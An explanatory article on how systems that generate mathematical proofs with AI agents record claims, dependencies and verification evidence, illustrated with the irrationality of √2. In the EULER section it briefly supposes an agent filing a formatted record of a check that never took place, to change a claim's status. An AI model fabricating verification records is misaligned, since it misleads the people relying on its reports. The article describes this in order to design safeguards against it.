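# Claim graphs and proof workspaces for machine-generated mathematics

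## Why is machine-generated mathematics hard to check?

Machine-generated mathematics consists of statements and proofs that a computer program writes. Today that program is usually a large language model, which learns from text and can write prose, formulas and code. In July 2025, as Liu recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By May 2026, an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

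AI models now write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. Some groups have therefore built systems that keep a structured record of the work alongside the finished paper. The record contains exact statements, links showing which statements depend on which others, and a log of checks.

### Proofs and referees

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved, and a conjecture is one that people suspect is true but nobody has proved. A proof is an argument that derives the statement from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems without gaps. A lemma is a smaller theorem that an author proves for use in a larger proof, and long proofs consist mostly of lemmas.

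The usual proof that no fraction squares to 2 uses two lemmas. The lowest-terms lemma is that every fraction equals some a/b in which a and b have no common factor. The evenness lemma is that if the square of a whole number is even, the number is even. Now suppose that a/b is in lowest terms and its square is 2. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and by the evenness lemma a = 2c for some whole number c. Substituting gives 4c² = 2b², or b² = 2c², so b is also even by the evenness lemma. Then a and b share the factor 2, which contradicts a/b being in lowest terms.

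A mathematician with a new theorem writes a paper, usually posts it as a preprint, and sends it to a journal. The editor may reject it immediately or ask one or more specialists to referee it. Referees look for the places where arguments of that sort tend to fail and work through those in full, but they rarely rederive every line. They send back questions, and the author responds by repairing the proof or withdrawing it. For a long paper, this can take a year or more.

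Checking a proof depends on dialogue as much as on reading. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman discusses the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who tries to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who withholds belief until the argument compels it. Mathematicians carry on this dialogue in seminars, in supervision, and in peer review, where the editor appoints a referee as the skeptic. Even when working alone, they write with an imagined objector in mind.

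### Agents, and three kinds of check

Most systems that prove theorems today are agents. Liu defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary software that chooses what text the model receives, runs tools for it and calls it again. In a simple design, one call to the model writes a proof, another checks it for faults, and the model revises the proof until the check finds no more. Rethlas works this way, and on one algebra problem it found a correct proof in 44 minutes where a strong model on its own had given a wrong one. Danus, a larger system, runs a group of agents that share a graph of verified facts, and it spent about five days on a single combinatorics problem. A run that long produces many intermediate statements, and the final proof may need only some of them.

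The fault-finding half of the loop is a *model verifier*, a language model that judges whether a proof in ordinary mathematical prose is correct. It takes little enough compute to run after every step. Its verdict depends a good deal on the model and how the harness uses it. Liu describes a number theory manuscript that three frontier systems reviewed over twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, an agent that proposes possible errors and then tests whether each is real, found one while running on an older model than at least one of the three. Liu develops these agents and chose the cases, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they do show that knowing a model checked a proof means little unless one also knows which model and what procedure were used.

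Human experts remain the standard for checking prose proofs. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research as a challenge called First Proof, and OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. According to Liu, about five of the ten solutions were still considered correct after that review. Reviewing even a single result can also take a lot of experts' time. A group of nine mathematicians verified and explained the unit-distance disproof.

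The remaining kind of check uses a *proof assistant*, a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer checks. The one in widest use for this work is Lean. Here is a complete theorem in it:

```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

The words before the first colon outside the brackets name the theorem and introduce n as an arbitrary natural number. The statement, n + 0 = n, follows that colon. Everything after `:=` is the proof, here the single word `rfl`. It is short for "reflexivity" and means that both sides turn into the same expression once one unfolds the definition of addition. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that decides whether a formal proof is valid, unfolds the definition and accepts the proof.

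If the author changed the statement to n + 0 = n + 1, the line would still be a well-formed statement, but the kernel would reject the proof. It would also reject `rfl` as a proof of 0 + n = n, although that statement is true. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so it can't unfold the addition when that number is an unknown n, and the proof needs induction. A rejection therefore means only that the given proof doesn't establish the statement.

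Serious formal proofs build on *Mathlib*, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long worked with Lean, explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Mathlib has been carefully checked by human experts and can be trusted. Friedman's essay contains a half-written Lean proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The proof imports Mathlib and uses its version of the lowest-terms lemma, but Lean marks that line as an error. The fact is true and any referee would accept the step, but the author has not yet fitted it to the exact form that Lean requires.

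The kernel checks every step of a proof, so people only have to read the formal statement and judge whether it matches the paper's theorem, which the kernel cannot check.

### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results from an unreleased model in a public code repository. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports 722 preprints on 372 problems. Liu gives the same numbers and adds that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, a figure that TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) also attributes to OpenAI. So roughly one attempted problem in eleven led to published results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another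 27%.

The results took little machine time to produce. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or some 1,100 hours for all 372 results, not counting problems the model failed to solve. Leech and colleagues guess, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000. But the papers can be long. One takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8.

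Buzzard writes that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which a computer can check. OpenAI's figure, which Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) takes from The Verge, is 300 formalized top-line results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. The 719 is presumably the original 722 less the three that OpenAI withdrew. Buzzard also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. These counts use different units (papers with any code, formalized main results, theorems) and do not quite reconcile, but it is safe to say that more than half of the manuscripts rested on prose alone.

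OpenAI warned in the repository's README that results without a formalization may contain errors and that the degree of verification varies from one result to the next (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). The first errors surfaced within a day. On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied. Buzzard notes on Xena that none of the three had Lean code. Within days OpenAI had also revised fourteen other manuscripts.

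Leech and colleagues note that repairs on that scale are normal at the frontier of mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small fraction, but it counts only what readers happened to find in the first days. When Liu and collaborators later ran OSVerify on eleven of the preprints, it found mistakes in every one. Some may be fixable in a line, so the result does not show that the eleven theorems are false, but it suggests that the early corrections were far from complete.

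Ordinary refereeing works poorly for a release of this kind, partly because of its volume. OpenAI listed itself as the author and named no mathematician, so a skeptic has no individual to question about the proofs. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The writing can also be poor. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

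### What a finished paper hides

Suppose an auditor receives the manuscripts, the Lean files and the list of corrections, and wants to know what to believe. Some simple questions are hard to answer even when a paper is well written.

One difficulty is knowing which statement is final. A paper gives its result in the title, the abstract, the introduction and the formal theorem, and these versions can differ. They may also differ because an agent set out to prove a conjecture and finished with a special case, as happened in about a quarter of OpenAI's families. The auditor has to compare the wording with the original problem, and repeat the comparison for each revision. It would help to record a *root statement*, the theorem or conjecture that the run sets out to settle, before the work begins.

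A checker also needs to know which earlier results each step uses. The proof above uses the evenness lemma twice and names it both times. Most authors would write "so b is even as well" the second time and leave the reader to supply the reason. An expert fills such gaps without noticing in a one-page proof, but over 199 pages, filling them is most of the work. Bibliographies don't solve the problem, because a paper can cite a result without depending on it. According to Leech and colleagues, four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function. Some may need it for their proofs and others may mention it only in passing, so an auditor has to read all four to find out.

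A finished paper also looks the same whatever checking it has had. "Verified" may mean that a model verifier raised no objection, that a specialist read the key lemma, or that the kernel accepted a formal proof of some intermediate result. The check may also have been done on an earlier draft, and readers can't tell whether it still applies without knowing which version was checked and what has changed since.

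Working out which results fail if one lemma is wrong takes the most work. In the case of the sign error, the connection was known, and three papers failed together. A larger case was still unresolved when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. One of the release's most celebrated papers gives a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either of them by then. A referee could go through all 62 pages, find no fault, and still not know whether the theorem holds. Checking the theorem requires checking its *dependency closure*, which is the claim together with everything its proof relies on, directly or indirectly.

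Formal code solves part of the problem. A complete Lean proof has exact dependencies because the kernel rejects any step that lacks a justification. But a formal proof can be far too long for anyone to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced in November 2026 came as a Lean formalization of reportedly 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. In the part of the OpenAI release that has no Lean code, the links between results are stated only in prose.

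To answer the auditor's questions, a record would have to store each claim separately, with its exact wording, assumptions and version, and mark one claim as the root statement. It would also have to link each claim to the claims its proof uses. Each check would need its own *verification record* of who or what checked which version, in what environment and with what result. The theorem about the square root of 2 would need three claims and two links. If someone then found a fault in the evenness lemma, a program could follow the link to the theorem and remove its accepted status, without changing the status of the lowest-terms lemma. The theorem might still be true, and someone might prove it another way, but nobody would keep citing it as proved.

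## What does a claim graph store?

A *claim graph* is a directed graph whose nodes are exact mathematical statements and whose edges show which statements a proof uses. Systems that build one usually keep it in a *workspace*, which is a set of files or a database that persists between calls to a model.

pAI/MSc, an open-source system from MIT, has a simple workspace of this kind. It turns a researcher's hypothesis, usually in the theory of machine learning, into a draft paper. As Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) explain in *pAI/MSc*, a user can switch on a group of mathematical agents, which write to a folder with four parts:

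- `claim_graph.json` holds the claims, their dependencies and a status for each claim. (JSON is a plain-text format made of named fields.)
- `proofs/` holds draft proofs.
- `checks/` holds the results of checks on those drafts.
- `lemma_library.md` collects intermediate results that later proofs can reuse.

The status has five possible values, which follow the order of the work: proposed, proved, verified, transcribed and failed. One agent proposes lemmas and theorems, and another drafts proofs. A verifying agent then looks for logical gaps, missing cases and faulty dependencies, while a separate agent runs numerical tests. The last agent copies accepted proofs into the paper. "Proved" is misleading, because it means only that a draft proof exists, before any checking. "Verified" is also weaker than it sounds, since Abdelmoneum and colleagues describe the verifying agents as "supportive checks,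 not substitutes for expert proof review".

The graph also helps the system decide what to work on. In an optional mode, pAI/MSc compares several strategies for proving a claim and scores each one. A quarter of the score depends on how many later claims a success would unblock, which the system can estimate only if the graph records which claims depend on which.

### A complete workspace and a true theorem

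pAI/MSc judges its own runs by an *artifact contract*. An artifact is a named, stored output that someone can inspect or rerun, and the contract lists the artifacts that a run must produce before the system reports success. The basic list includes a literature review, a research plan, an assessment of the results and the paper itself. Stricter settings add checks on theorem dependencies, on the acceptance status of claims and on whether a reader can trace each claim to its support. The system's internal reviewer also caps a paper's score at 4 if a formal claim lacks a proof sketch or a record of checking, and it reserves 8 and above for papers that are nearly ready to publish.

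The contract came about because Abdelmoneum and colleagues found that long runs became unreliable when the state of the work existed only in the agents' conversation. Keeping that state in files lets a person stop, inspect and resume a run, and makes it harder to mistake a fluent draft for a finished result.

A program can test most of the contract without doing any mathematics. Suppose an agent proposes the false lemma that every even number is a multiple of 4 and writes a plausible proof of it, and the verifying agent misses the error. The JSON file still parses, the proof is in the right folder and every dependency points to an existing claim, so the workspace can still satisfy the contract. Abdelmoneum and colleagues guarantee a complete and structurally valid workspace, but they say it may still contain errors, gaps and undetected earlier work.

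### Earlier records of arguments

People were writing down the structure of arguments long before language models. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (Park, 2026) traces several lines of this work. In the late 1960s N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, a language in which an author gives every mathematical object and assertion an explicit name so that a computer can check the text. Leslie Lamport later urged mathematicians to write hierarchical proofs, with named steps that let a reader move between the outline and the details. The theory graphs of OMDoc/MMT connect whole mathematical theories by the interpretations between them. Proofscape is closer to a claim graph because its nodes hold the assertions, assumptions and definitions of an informal proof, and a reader can expand any step. Lean blueprints, the subject of a later section, link a written plan to a formal proof.

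Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, gives an economic argument for such records. An author has something like a graph in mind and flattens it into prose, so each reader who wants to check the paper must rebuild the graph. If the author records it once, every later reader is spared that work. Ma adds that when a model writes the paper, there may never have been a graph behind the prose. In that case, requiring the model to record one would also force it to commit to a structure that someone can check.

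### The fields of a claim

The proof that the square root of 2 is irrational is small enough to store in full. Separating out its middle step gives four claims:

- L1: If n is an integer and n² is even, then n is even.
- L2: Every rational number equals p/q for some integers p and q that are not both even, with q ≠ 0.
- L3: If p and q are integers and p² = 2q², then p and q are both even.
- Root: No rational number x satisfies x² = 2.

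L1 holds because an odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square, 4k² + 4k + 1, is odd. L2 holds because we can halve the top and bottom of any fraction until they are not both even. This takes finitely many steps, since repeatedly halving a nonzero integer eventually gives a non-integer. L3 is the calculation from the previous section, which uses L1 once for p and once for q. The root follows as before, because L2 gives a p and q that are not both even, but L3 implies that both are even.

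**Statement and assumptions.** L1 is false without the words "n is an integer". The square of √2 is 2, which is even, but √2 is not an even integer. So a record must store the assumptions with the statement. In Park's scheme, each claim includes its context, such as the objects involved, any substitutions and the conventions in force. The same formula can then belong to different claims. For instance, p² = 2q² is an assumption in L3, but in the proof of the root it follows from x² = 2.

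Some systems do more to make a claim's meaning precise. EULER (Ren, 2026) is a group of agents that work on open conjectures by translating them into fields with better tools. Before the search begins, the system fixes both the conjecture and its exact negation, which makes clear what a counterexample would have to satisfy. For the root, a counterexample would be a rational number whose square is 2. The system also lists the smallest and most degenerate cases, where careless statements often fail.

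**Version.** Suppose a referee approves L2 and someone then adds the condition q ≠ 0. The approval applies to the old wording. In EULER, any change to a statement creates a new version, and earlier evidence stays with the version it was produced for. Using that evidence for the new version requires another review.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ansatz, a research system from UCLA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that gives each version of a claim its own identifier. Ansatz applies SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, to the problem, the statement, its proof, a glossary and the claims on which the proof depends. The identifier is the first 16 characters of the result. In practice, a change to any of these inputs always gives a new identifier, but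 tidying the spacing or correcting a citation does not. If L3 cites L1 by its identifier, the citation keeps pointing to the exact text of L1 that L3's proof used.

**Dependencies.** In Park's graphs, an edge from one claim to another means that the chosen proof of the later claim uses the earlier one. Citations, equivalences and similarities between claims go into separate lists, so a result that a paper mentions only in passing gets no edge.

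In a prose proof, an author or a model still has to identify and declare the edges. Jiang and colleagues point out that a record of declared premises can't establish that none were left out. For example, the proof of L2 above relies on the fact that repeated halving must stop, which is a form of induction and has no node in the graph. Nobody would object to that omission, but in a research paper an undeclared premise can be the one that fails.

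A program can check that each existing edge points to a stored claim and that the graph has no cycles, since proving two claims from each other establishes neither. The hosted version of Ansatz makes both checks, while the stand-alone version leaves them to the agents. Park's rule is to report a cycle and find the mistake, because deleting an edge would remove the cycle without repairing the argument.

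### Joint premises and alternative proofs

The root has another well-known proof. Let F be the theorem that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way. If p² = 2q² for positive whole numbers p and q, then p² has an even number of factors of 2, as every square does, and 2q² has an odd number. F rules this out because p² and 2q² are the same number.

A graph with plain edges would now have arrows into the root from L2, L3 and F. If someone finds a fault in L2, the root should keep its support, because the proof from F doesn't use L2. But the arrows don't show this. They would be the same if a single proof needed all three claims, and in that case the root would lose its support.

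Park solves the problem by storing *inference records*. Each record has a set of input claims, one output claim and the type of step, such as a substitution or the application of a theorem. It also stores the context, the source passage that supports the step, the state of any review, and a label for the proof the step belongs to. Inputs in the same record are joint premises (AND), while different records with the same output are alternative proofs (OR). The root then depends on (L2 AND L3) OR F, so losing L2 disables one record and leaves the other intact.

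To study or publish one argument, Park selects one record for each claim that the argument derives. These records must agree on any choices they share. Merging the premises of both proofs would describe an argument that nobody has given.

Ansatz handles alternatives differently because it identifies a claim by its proof as well as its statement, so two proofs of the root would become two separate entries. That is safe, but if L2 failed, a later theorem that cites the entry based on L2 would lose its support, even though the store contains a sound proof of the same statement. Someone would have to change the citation to the other entry.

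### Work to do and claims already made

A long run also produces information about what the agents have tried and what they should do next. In EULER, Ren keeps this information in a separate *task graph* of searches, tests, reviews and budgets, whose edges give the order of work. The claim graph contains statements, lemmas and counterexamples, and its edges are mathematical relations such as "this proof uses that lemma" or "this example refutes that conjecture".

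One of EULER's results illustrates the difference. The Zhao conjecture concerns sequences of elements from a finite group, in which elements may repeat. EULER translated the problem into a form that a program could search exhaustively. The first translation merged repeated elements and failed a check that compares the translated object with the original. With a corrected translation, the search found a counterexample. Another program then checked the relevant subsets independently, and a human reviewer tested the example against each condition of the original conjecture. The agents' work on the first translation was a completed task, but it added nothing to what anyone knew about the conjecture.

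Three kinds of object connect the graphs. Agents submit *candidates*, which are possible claims. They store artifacts such as proof files and programs. Each check then produces a *verification record*, which in EULER has these common fields:

- an identifier for the record and the version of the claim
- the checker, the software environment and a hash of the input
- the result and its scope
- any axioms or outside facts that the check used
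- the files it produced and the time it took

Different checks add their own fields. A human reviewer lists the critical steps of the proof and the first unresolved gap. A program's record summarizes its input and output, and a Lean record includes the name of the formal theorem and an audit of its axioms. The scope field prevents the common exaggeration of treating a partial check as a full one. If a program tests L1 for every n up to 20, the record supports L1 only for those numbers. A separate program, not the checker, combines the records and updates the claim's state, under rules that the next section covers.

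To test whether the two graphs help when work is interrupted, Ren restarted a project three times, changing one assumption before the second restart and one theorem before the third.

| Result | No lasting record | Task graph only | Task and claim graphs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Searches repeated | 29 | 13 | 4 |
| Conclusions based on outdated versions | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Minutes to recover | 93 | 56 | 34 |
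| Unrelated claims rechecked | 25 | 14 | 5 |

The task graph alone removed more than half of the repeated searches. Adding the claim graph eliminated the outdated conclusions, as one would expect, because only the claim graph links each conclusion to the versions it used. The test was small, was run by EULER's developer, and did not test the claim graph by itself. It measured recovery after changes, not whether the graphs help agents find better proofs.

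### What "verified" can mean

pAI/MSc gives each claim one status. That is convenient for routing work between agents, but it can't represent a claim that has passed one sort of check and failed another. A Lean proof may be valid while its formal statement covers fewer cases than the original theorem. Calling that claim verified would mislead readers, and calling it failed would throw away a correct proof.

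Ren replaces the single status with four *evidence axes*. The machine axis records whether an independent program can replay a calculation or whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof. The semantic axis records whether a formal or translated statement means the same as the original. The independent review axis records reviewers' judgments of the critical parts of the argument, including any disagreement. The composition axis records whether the lower claims together imply the one above. For the root, this means checking that L2 and L3 combine into a contradiction, separately from checking whether each is true.

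Jiang and colleagues make a similar but finer division in Ansätze, the public platform built around Ansatz. It distinguishes eight types of evidence, none of which implies another. The table compares them with the parts of EULER that address roughly the same question.

| Question | EULER | Ansätze |
|---|---|---|
| Did the work finish? | Task graph | Process state |
| What did the agents try? | Task graph | Exploration record |
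| Does a program accept the proof? | Machine axis | Formal check |
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | Semantic axis | Statement fidelity |
| Does a separate reviewer accept the argument? | Independent-review axis | Model-verifier acceptance, external review |
| Do the lower claims support the one above? | Composition axis | Dependency closure |
| Where did this file come from? | Verification record | Provenance |

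Two of the matches are loose. Ansätze separates acceptance by a model from review by experts, and the expert judgment has to come from outside the system. This distinction is useful when models do most of the reviewing. Its dependency closure tracks whether the declared premises are accepted and whether any of them has an error, but it doesn't separately test whether they are enough to prove the claim that depends on them. The model verifier checks this when it reads the proof.

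The platform can show check results that seem to contradict each other but don't. A model verifier may have accepted a prose proof whose Lean version still has missing steps. The kernel may have accepted a Lean proof even though no one has compared its statement with the original. A formal check can go out of date when someone edits the proof.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrate another combination with a deliberately wrong manuscript. One lemma states that the product of two odd integers is even, and a theorem concludes that the square of an odd integer is therefore even. The step from the lemma to the theorem is valid, so Ansätze shows the theorem as locally checked but blocked by an error in the lemma. The developers scripted the reviews for this demonstration, so it tests how the platform passes errors along, not whether a model would notice them.

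The process state needs its own field because a reader who sees only that a job is "finished" may wrongly assume that the paper passed review. For example, a user asked the platform to analyze a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, and the job is marked as finished. Of the paper's 81 recorded statements, the model reviewer passed 10 and reported gaps in 60, including Theorem 1.1, and 11 remained unchecked. These are a model's opinions, and some of the gaps may be spurious.

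### The square root of 2 as a record

The record below stores the root claim. Its format is an illustration that combines Park's inference records, Ren's evidence axes, and pAI/MSc's folder names.

```
{
  "id": "ROOT",
  "version": 1,
  "assumptions": ["x is a rational number"],
  "statement": "x^2 is not equal to 2",
  "proofs": [
    {
      "id": "A",
      "inputs": ["L2.v1", "L3.v1"],
      "file": "proofs/root_A.md",
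      "checks": ["checks/root_A_review.json"]
    },
    {
      "id": "B",
      "inputs": ["F.v1"],
      "file": "proofs/root_B.md",
      "checks": []
    }
  ],
  "selected_proof": "A",
  "evidence": {
    "machine": "unchecked",
    "semantic": "unchecked",
    "independent_review": "accepted",
    "composition": "closure complete"
  }
}
```

Proof A requires all of its inputs together, and proof B is an alternative to proof A. Each input includes a version number. The review applies only to proof A, so it doesn't support proof B. The evidence fields describe only the selected proof. The machine and semantic fields are still unchecked because nobody has written a Lean version.

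Once the claims are in this form, a program can measure the shape of the argument. Park defines two quantities. The *depth* D of a claim v is the length of the longest chain of dependencies that leads to it:

- D(v) = 0 if v has no inputs in the graph
- D(v) = 1 + the largest depth among its inputs otherwise

The *bulk* S(v) is the number of different edges among v and all the claims on which it depends, directly or indirectly.

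If we take L1 and L2 as the starting points of proof A, both have depth 0. L3 uses L1 and has depth 1. The root uses L2 and L3, so its depth is 1 + max(0, 1) = 2. The edges are L1 → L3, L2 → root and L3 → root, which gives a bulk of 3. L3 uses L1 twice, but that counts as one edge. Park also counts shared parts of an argument only once. If two lemmas rest on the same earlier result, adding their separate bulks would count that result's supporting edges twice.

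These numbers depend on which proof is chosen and how it is written down. The previous section treated the same argument as three claims with two links, which gives a depth of 1 and a bulk of 2. Making L3 a separate claim raised both numbers without changing the mathematics. Choosing proof B instead gives a depth of 1 and a bulk of 1. Comparing two papers therefore requires fixing the choice of proof and using the same rules for how finely to split the steps and where to stop. Park sets out such rules but has not yet measured how consistently people or models apply them to real papers.

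Depth and bulk also don't measure difficulty, originality, importance or truth. Replacing L1 with a false statement would change neither number. Proof B looks simpler because the graph leaves out F's proof and treats F as a starting point with depth 0. Unique factorization takes more work to prove than L1, L2 and L3 together.

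## How does a claim become accepted?

A claim graph can contain false lemmas, so a system needs a rule for deciding which claims later proofs may use. A formal proof is accepted if it passes the kernel's check. Acceptance of a proof in ordinary mathematical prose depends on model verifiers, sometimes with help from programs and people. In Danus, Albilich and EULER, some agents propose claims and others certify them, but the three systems differ in how a proposed claim becomes accepted.

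### Danus: submit, verify, repair

*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three kinds of agent. A main agent plans the search and directs three to nine workers, which run in parallel. Each worker usually concentrates on one claim, such as a lemma or a counterexample. A verifier judges what the workers submit, and a claim that passes becomes a *fact* in a graph that all the workers share.

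Take L3 from the previous section, which says that if p and q are integers and p² = 2q², then p and q are both even. Suppose that L1, the evenness lemma, is already a fact. L3 might then pass through Danus like this:

1. A worker submits the statement of L3, a proof, and the identifier of L1, the only fact that the proof uses.
2. Danus starts a fresh verifier with no memory of earlier submissions. The verifier reads the proof and can open L1 in the fact graph to check that the proof applies it correctly.
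3. The proof shows that p is even and then says only that q is even "as well". The verifier rejects it and describes the gap.
4. The worker adds the missing step, a second use of L1, and resubmits. Another fresh verifier reads the new version.
5. The proof passes. Danus stores L3 with its proof and adds an edge from L1 to L3.

From then on, any worker can use L3 without proving it again, but each fact is only as reliable as the facts it depends on. In the largest run that Liu and colleagues report, the final theorem depends on 664 facts in chains up to 54 deep.

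The main agent cannot add facts. Every hour or two it reads the workers' logs and the fact graph, decides which approaches to continue, and reassigns the workers. At most once an hour, it can also ask GPT-5.5-pro, a stronger and more expensive model, for advice. Danus saves the advice in a shared memory outside the fact graph. If the advice includes a useful lemma, a worker still has to prove it and the verifier has to accept the proof. The search ends when the main agent finds the root statement, or its refutation, among the facts.

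Danus reuses the workers and verifier from Rethlas, the simpler loop described earlier, almost unchanged, and developers can replace the verifier without redesigning the loop. Liu reports that in one later test, Rethlas ran on GPT-6 Astra with OSVerify as its verifier and proved the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, with no human help. The same model without Rethlas had needed many rounds of human guidance.

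### Albilich: patches to a shared proof state

Danus's fact graph contains only accepted claims. Albilich, which Gong, Zeng and Yang describe in *ALBILICH* (2026), keeps the whole proof attempt in a versioned database, including claims that its agents have rejected or replaced. It stores claims, the inferences that connect them, and *routes*, which are chains of inferences that an agent proposes as proofs. It also stores source records, computer output and the history of changes. The root statement stays fixed throughout the run.

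No agent can edit the database directly. When an agent starts a task, it receives a snapshot of the relevant part of the proof state. It returns a *patch*, which is a proposed edit with five parts:

π = (ρ, b, X, Ω, η)

- ρ is the role of the agent that submits the patch.
- b is the base revision, meaning the numbered version of the database that the agent worked from.
- X lists the objects that the patch affects.
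- Ω lists the operations that the agent requests.
- η is the supporting evidence.

For example, a researcher agent working from revision 41 might ask to add a proof of L3 that uses L1, with the proof file as evidence. If Sₜ is the state at revision t, Albilich computes the next state by a simple rule:

- Sₜ₊₁ = Apply(Sₜ, π) if the patch is valid.
- Sₜ₊₁ = LogReject(Sₜ, π) otherwise.

To be valid, a patch must have the right format, include the required evidence, and mention only objects that exist. Its base revision must be compatible with the current state, and the agent's role must allow it to request every operation in the patch. Albilich applies a valid patch in full. If a patch is invalid, Albilich leaves the mathematics unchanged and logs the reason for the rejection.

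These tests concern permissions and bookkeeping, so a program can run them without understanding the proof. When Albilich applies the researcher's patch, L3 gains a proposed proof but remains unverified. Its status changes only after a verifier reads the proof and submits its own patch.

Because agents work in parallel, the state may change before a patch arrives. Suppose the database has reached revision 43 when the researcher submits the proof of L3. If the intervening patches changed only L2, Albilich can still consider the proof, since L3 and its dependency closure are unchanged. If one of them changed L1, the proof may rely on wording that no longer exists. An agent then has to produce the result again, or a verifier has to check it against the current state.

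Albilich has nine roles, and only three of them can change the mathematical status of anything:

| Role | Task | Authority over status |
|---|---|---|
| Strict verifier | Checks an argument and its premises, sources and computations | Verify |
| Integration verifier | Checks that a route proves the root statement | Integrate |
| Counterexample validator | Checks that an example meets the hypotheses and contradicts the claim | Refute |
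| Researcher | Writes and repairs proofs, and runs computations | None |
| Adversarial researcher | Looks for obstacles and counterexamples | None |
| Literature researcher | Records theorems from primary sources | None |
| PhD advisor | Finds bottlenecks and redirects the search | None |
| Writer | Writes up accepted proofs and partial results | None |
| Scheduler | Chooses the next task | None |

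The strict verifier gives a claim the status `informally_verified`. Albilich also defines `formally_verified` for claims that a proof assistant has checked, but Gong and colleagues leave that feature to a later version. The composition check, which the next section covers, is called integration in Albilich.

When the strict verifier finds a gap or a missing hypothesis, it returns a *debt*, a record of what is missing from the argument. For the first draft of L3, the debt would be a reason why q is even. The researcher can supply the reason, but the debt stays open until the appropriate verifier accepts the repair. The scheduler creates new tasks from the list of debts, called the *debt ledger*, and gives priority to debts that block a route to the root statement.

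A blocking debt anywhere in a route's dependency closure prevents integration, but other debts can remain after a run succeeds. Albilich answered Problem 21.142 of the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open problems in group theory, by verifying ten of the run's eleven claims and integrating one route, yet the public report on that run still lists some unresolved debts. An unresolved debt can therefore show that a proof is incomplete only if the theorem depends on it.

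### EULER: six conditions for admission

In Albilich, a verifier can request a change in a claim's status. EULER's verifiers, as noted earlier, only file records, and a separate program acts on them. Ren gives that program's rule for admitting a candidate claim c to the graph as:

admit(c) = contract(c) ∧ scope(c) ∧ deps(c) ∧ evidence(c) ∧ semantic(c) ∧ compose(c)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a candidate must meet every condition that applies to it. The table illustrates each condition with the proof about the square root of 2.

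| Condition | What it tests | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| contract | The candidate uses the agreed version of the statement | A proof of L2 written before someone added q ≠ 0 |
| scope | The result covers the right objects | A test of L1 for n up to 20, offered as proof for every integer |
| deps | The dependencies are in order | A proof of L3 that uses an outdated version of L1 |
| evidence | The candidate has the evidence it needs | A proof of the root that nobody has reviewed |
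| semantic | A translated statement means the same as the original | A Lean version of the root that covers only whole numbers |
| compose | The parts together prove the claim | L3 offered as a proof of the root without L2 |

The contract also determines which of the conditions apply. A finite counterexample may advance once a program has reproduced it and a checker has confirmed that it satisfies the assumptions. A general theorem usually needs independent mathematical review. A formal result must also pass the composition check to settle the root statement.

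Ren also lets a record of uncertain origin support a claim, but the record can't change the status of the root statement by itself. Otherwise an agent could change that status by filing a neatly formatted record of a check that never took place.

### Stages instead of shared claims

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts or rejects each proof as a whole. For hard problems, a planning agent first divides the argument into precise intermediate claims and marks the hardest ones, then a proving agent writes a complete proof that follows the plan. A structural verifier first compares the proved statement with the original problem word by word and looks for missing parts, bad citations and circular reasoning. If it finds no fault, a detailed verifier marks each assertion as pass, fail or uncertain. After a failure, a regulator agent chooses whether to revise the proof,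 revise the plan or start with a new plan. A final agent accepts or rejects the proof based on the verifiers' reports.

QED has less to share between attempts than Danus does, since a sound lemma in a rejected proof isn't accepted on its own. The advantage is that the verifiers see the complete argument and can compare its conclusion directly with the problem.

### Why the author of a proof cannot certify it

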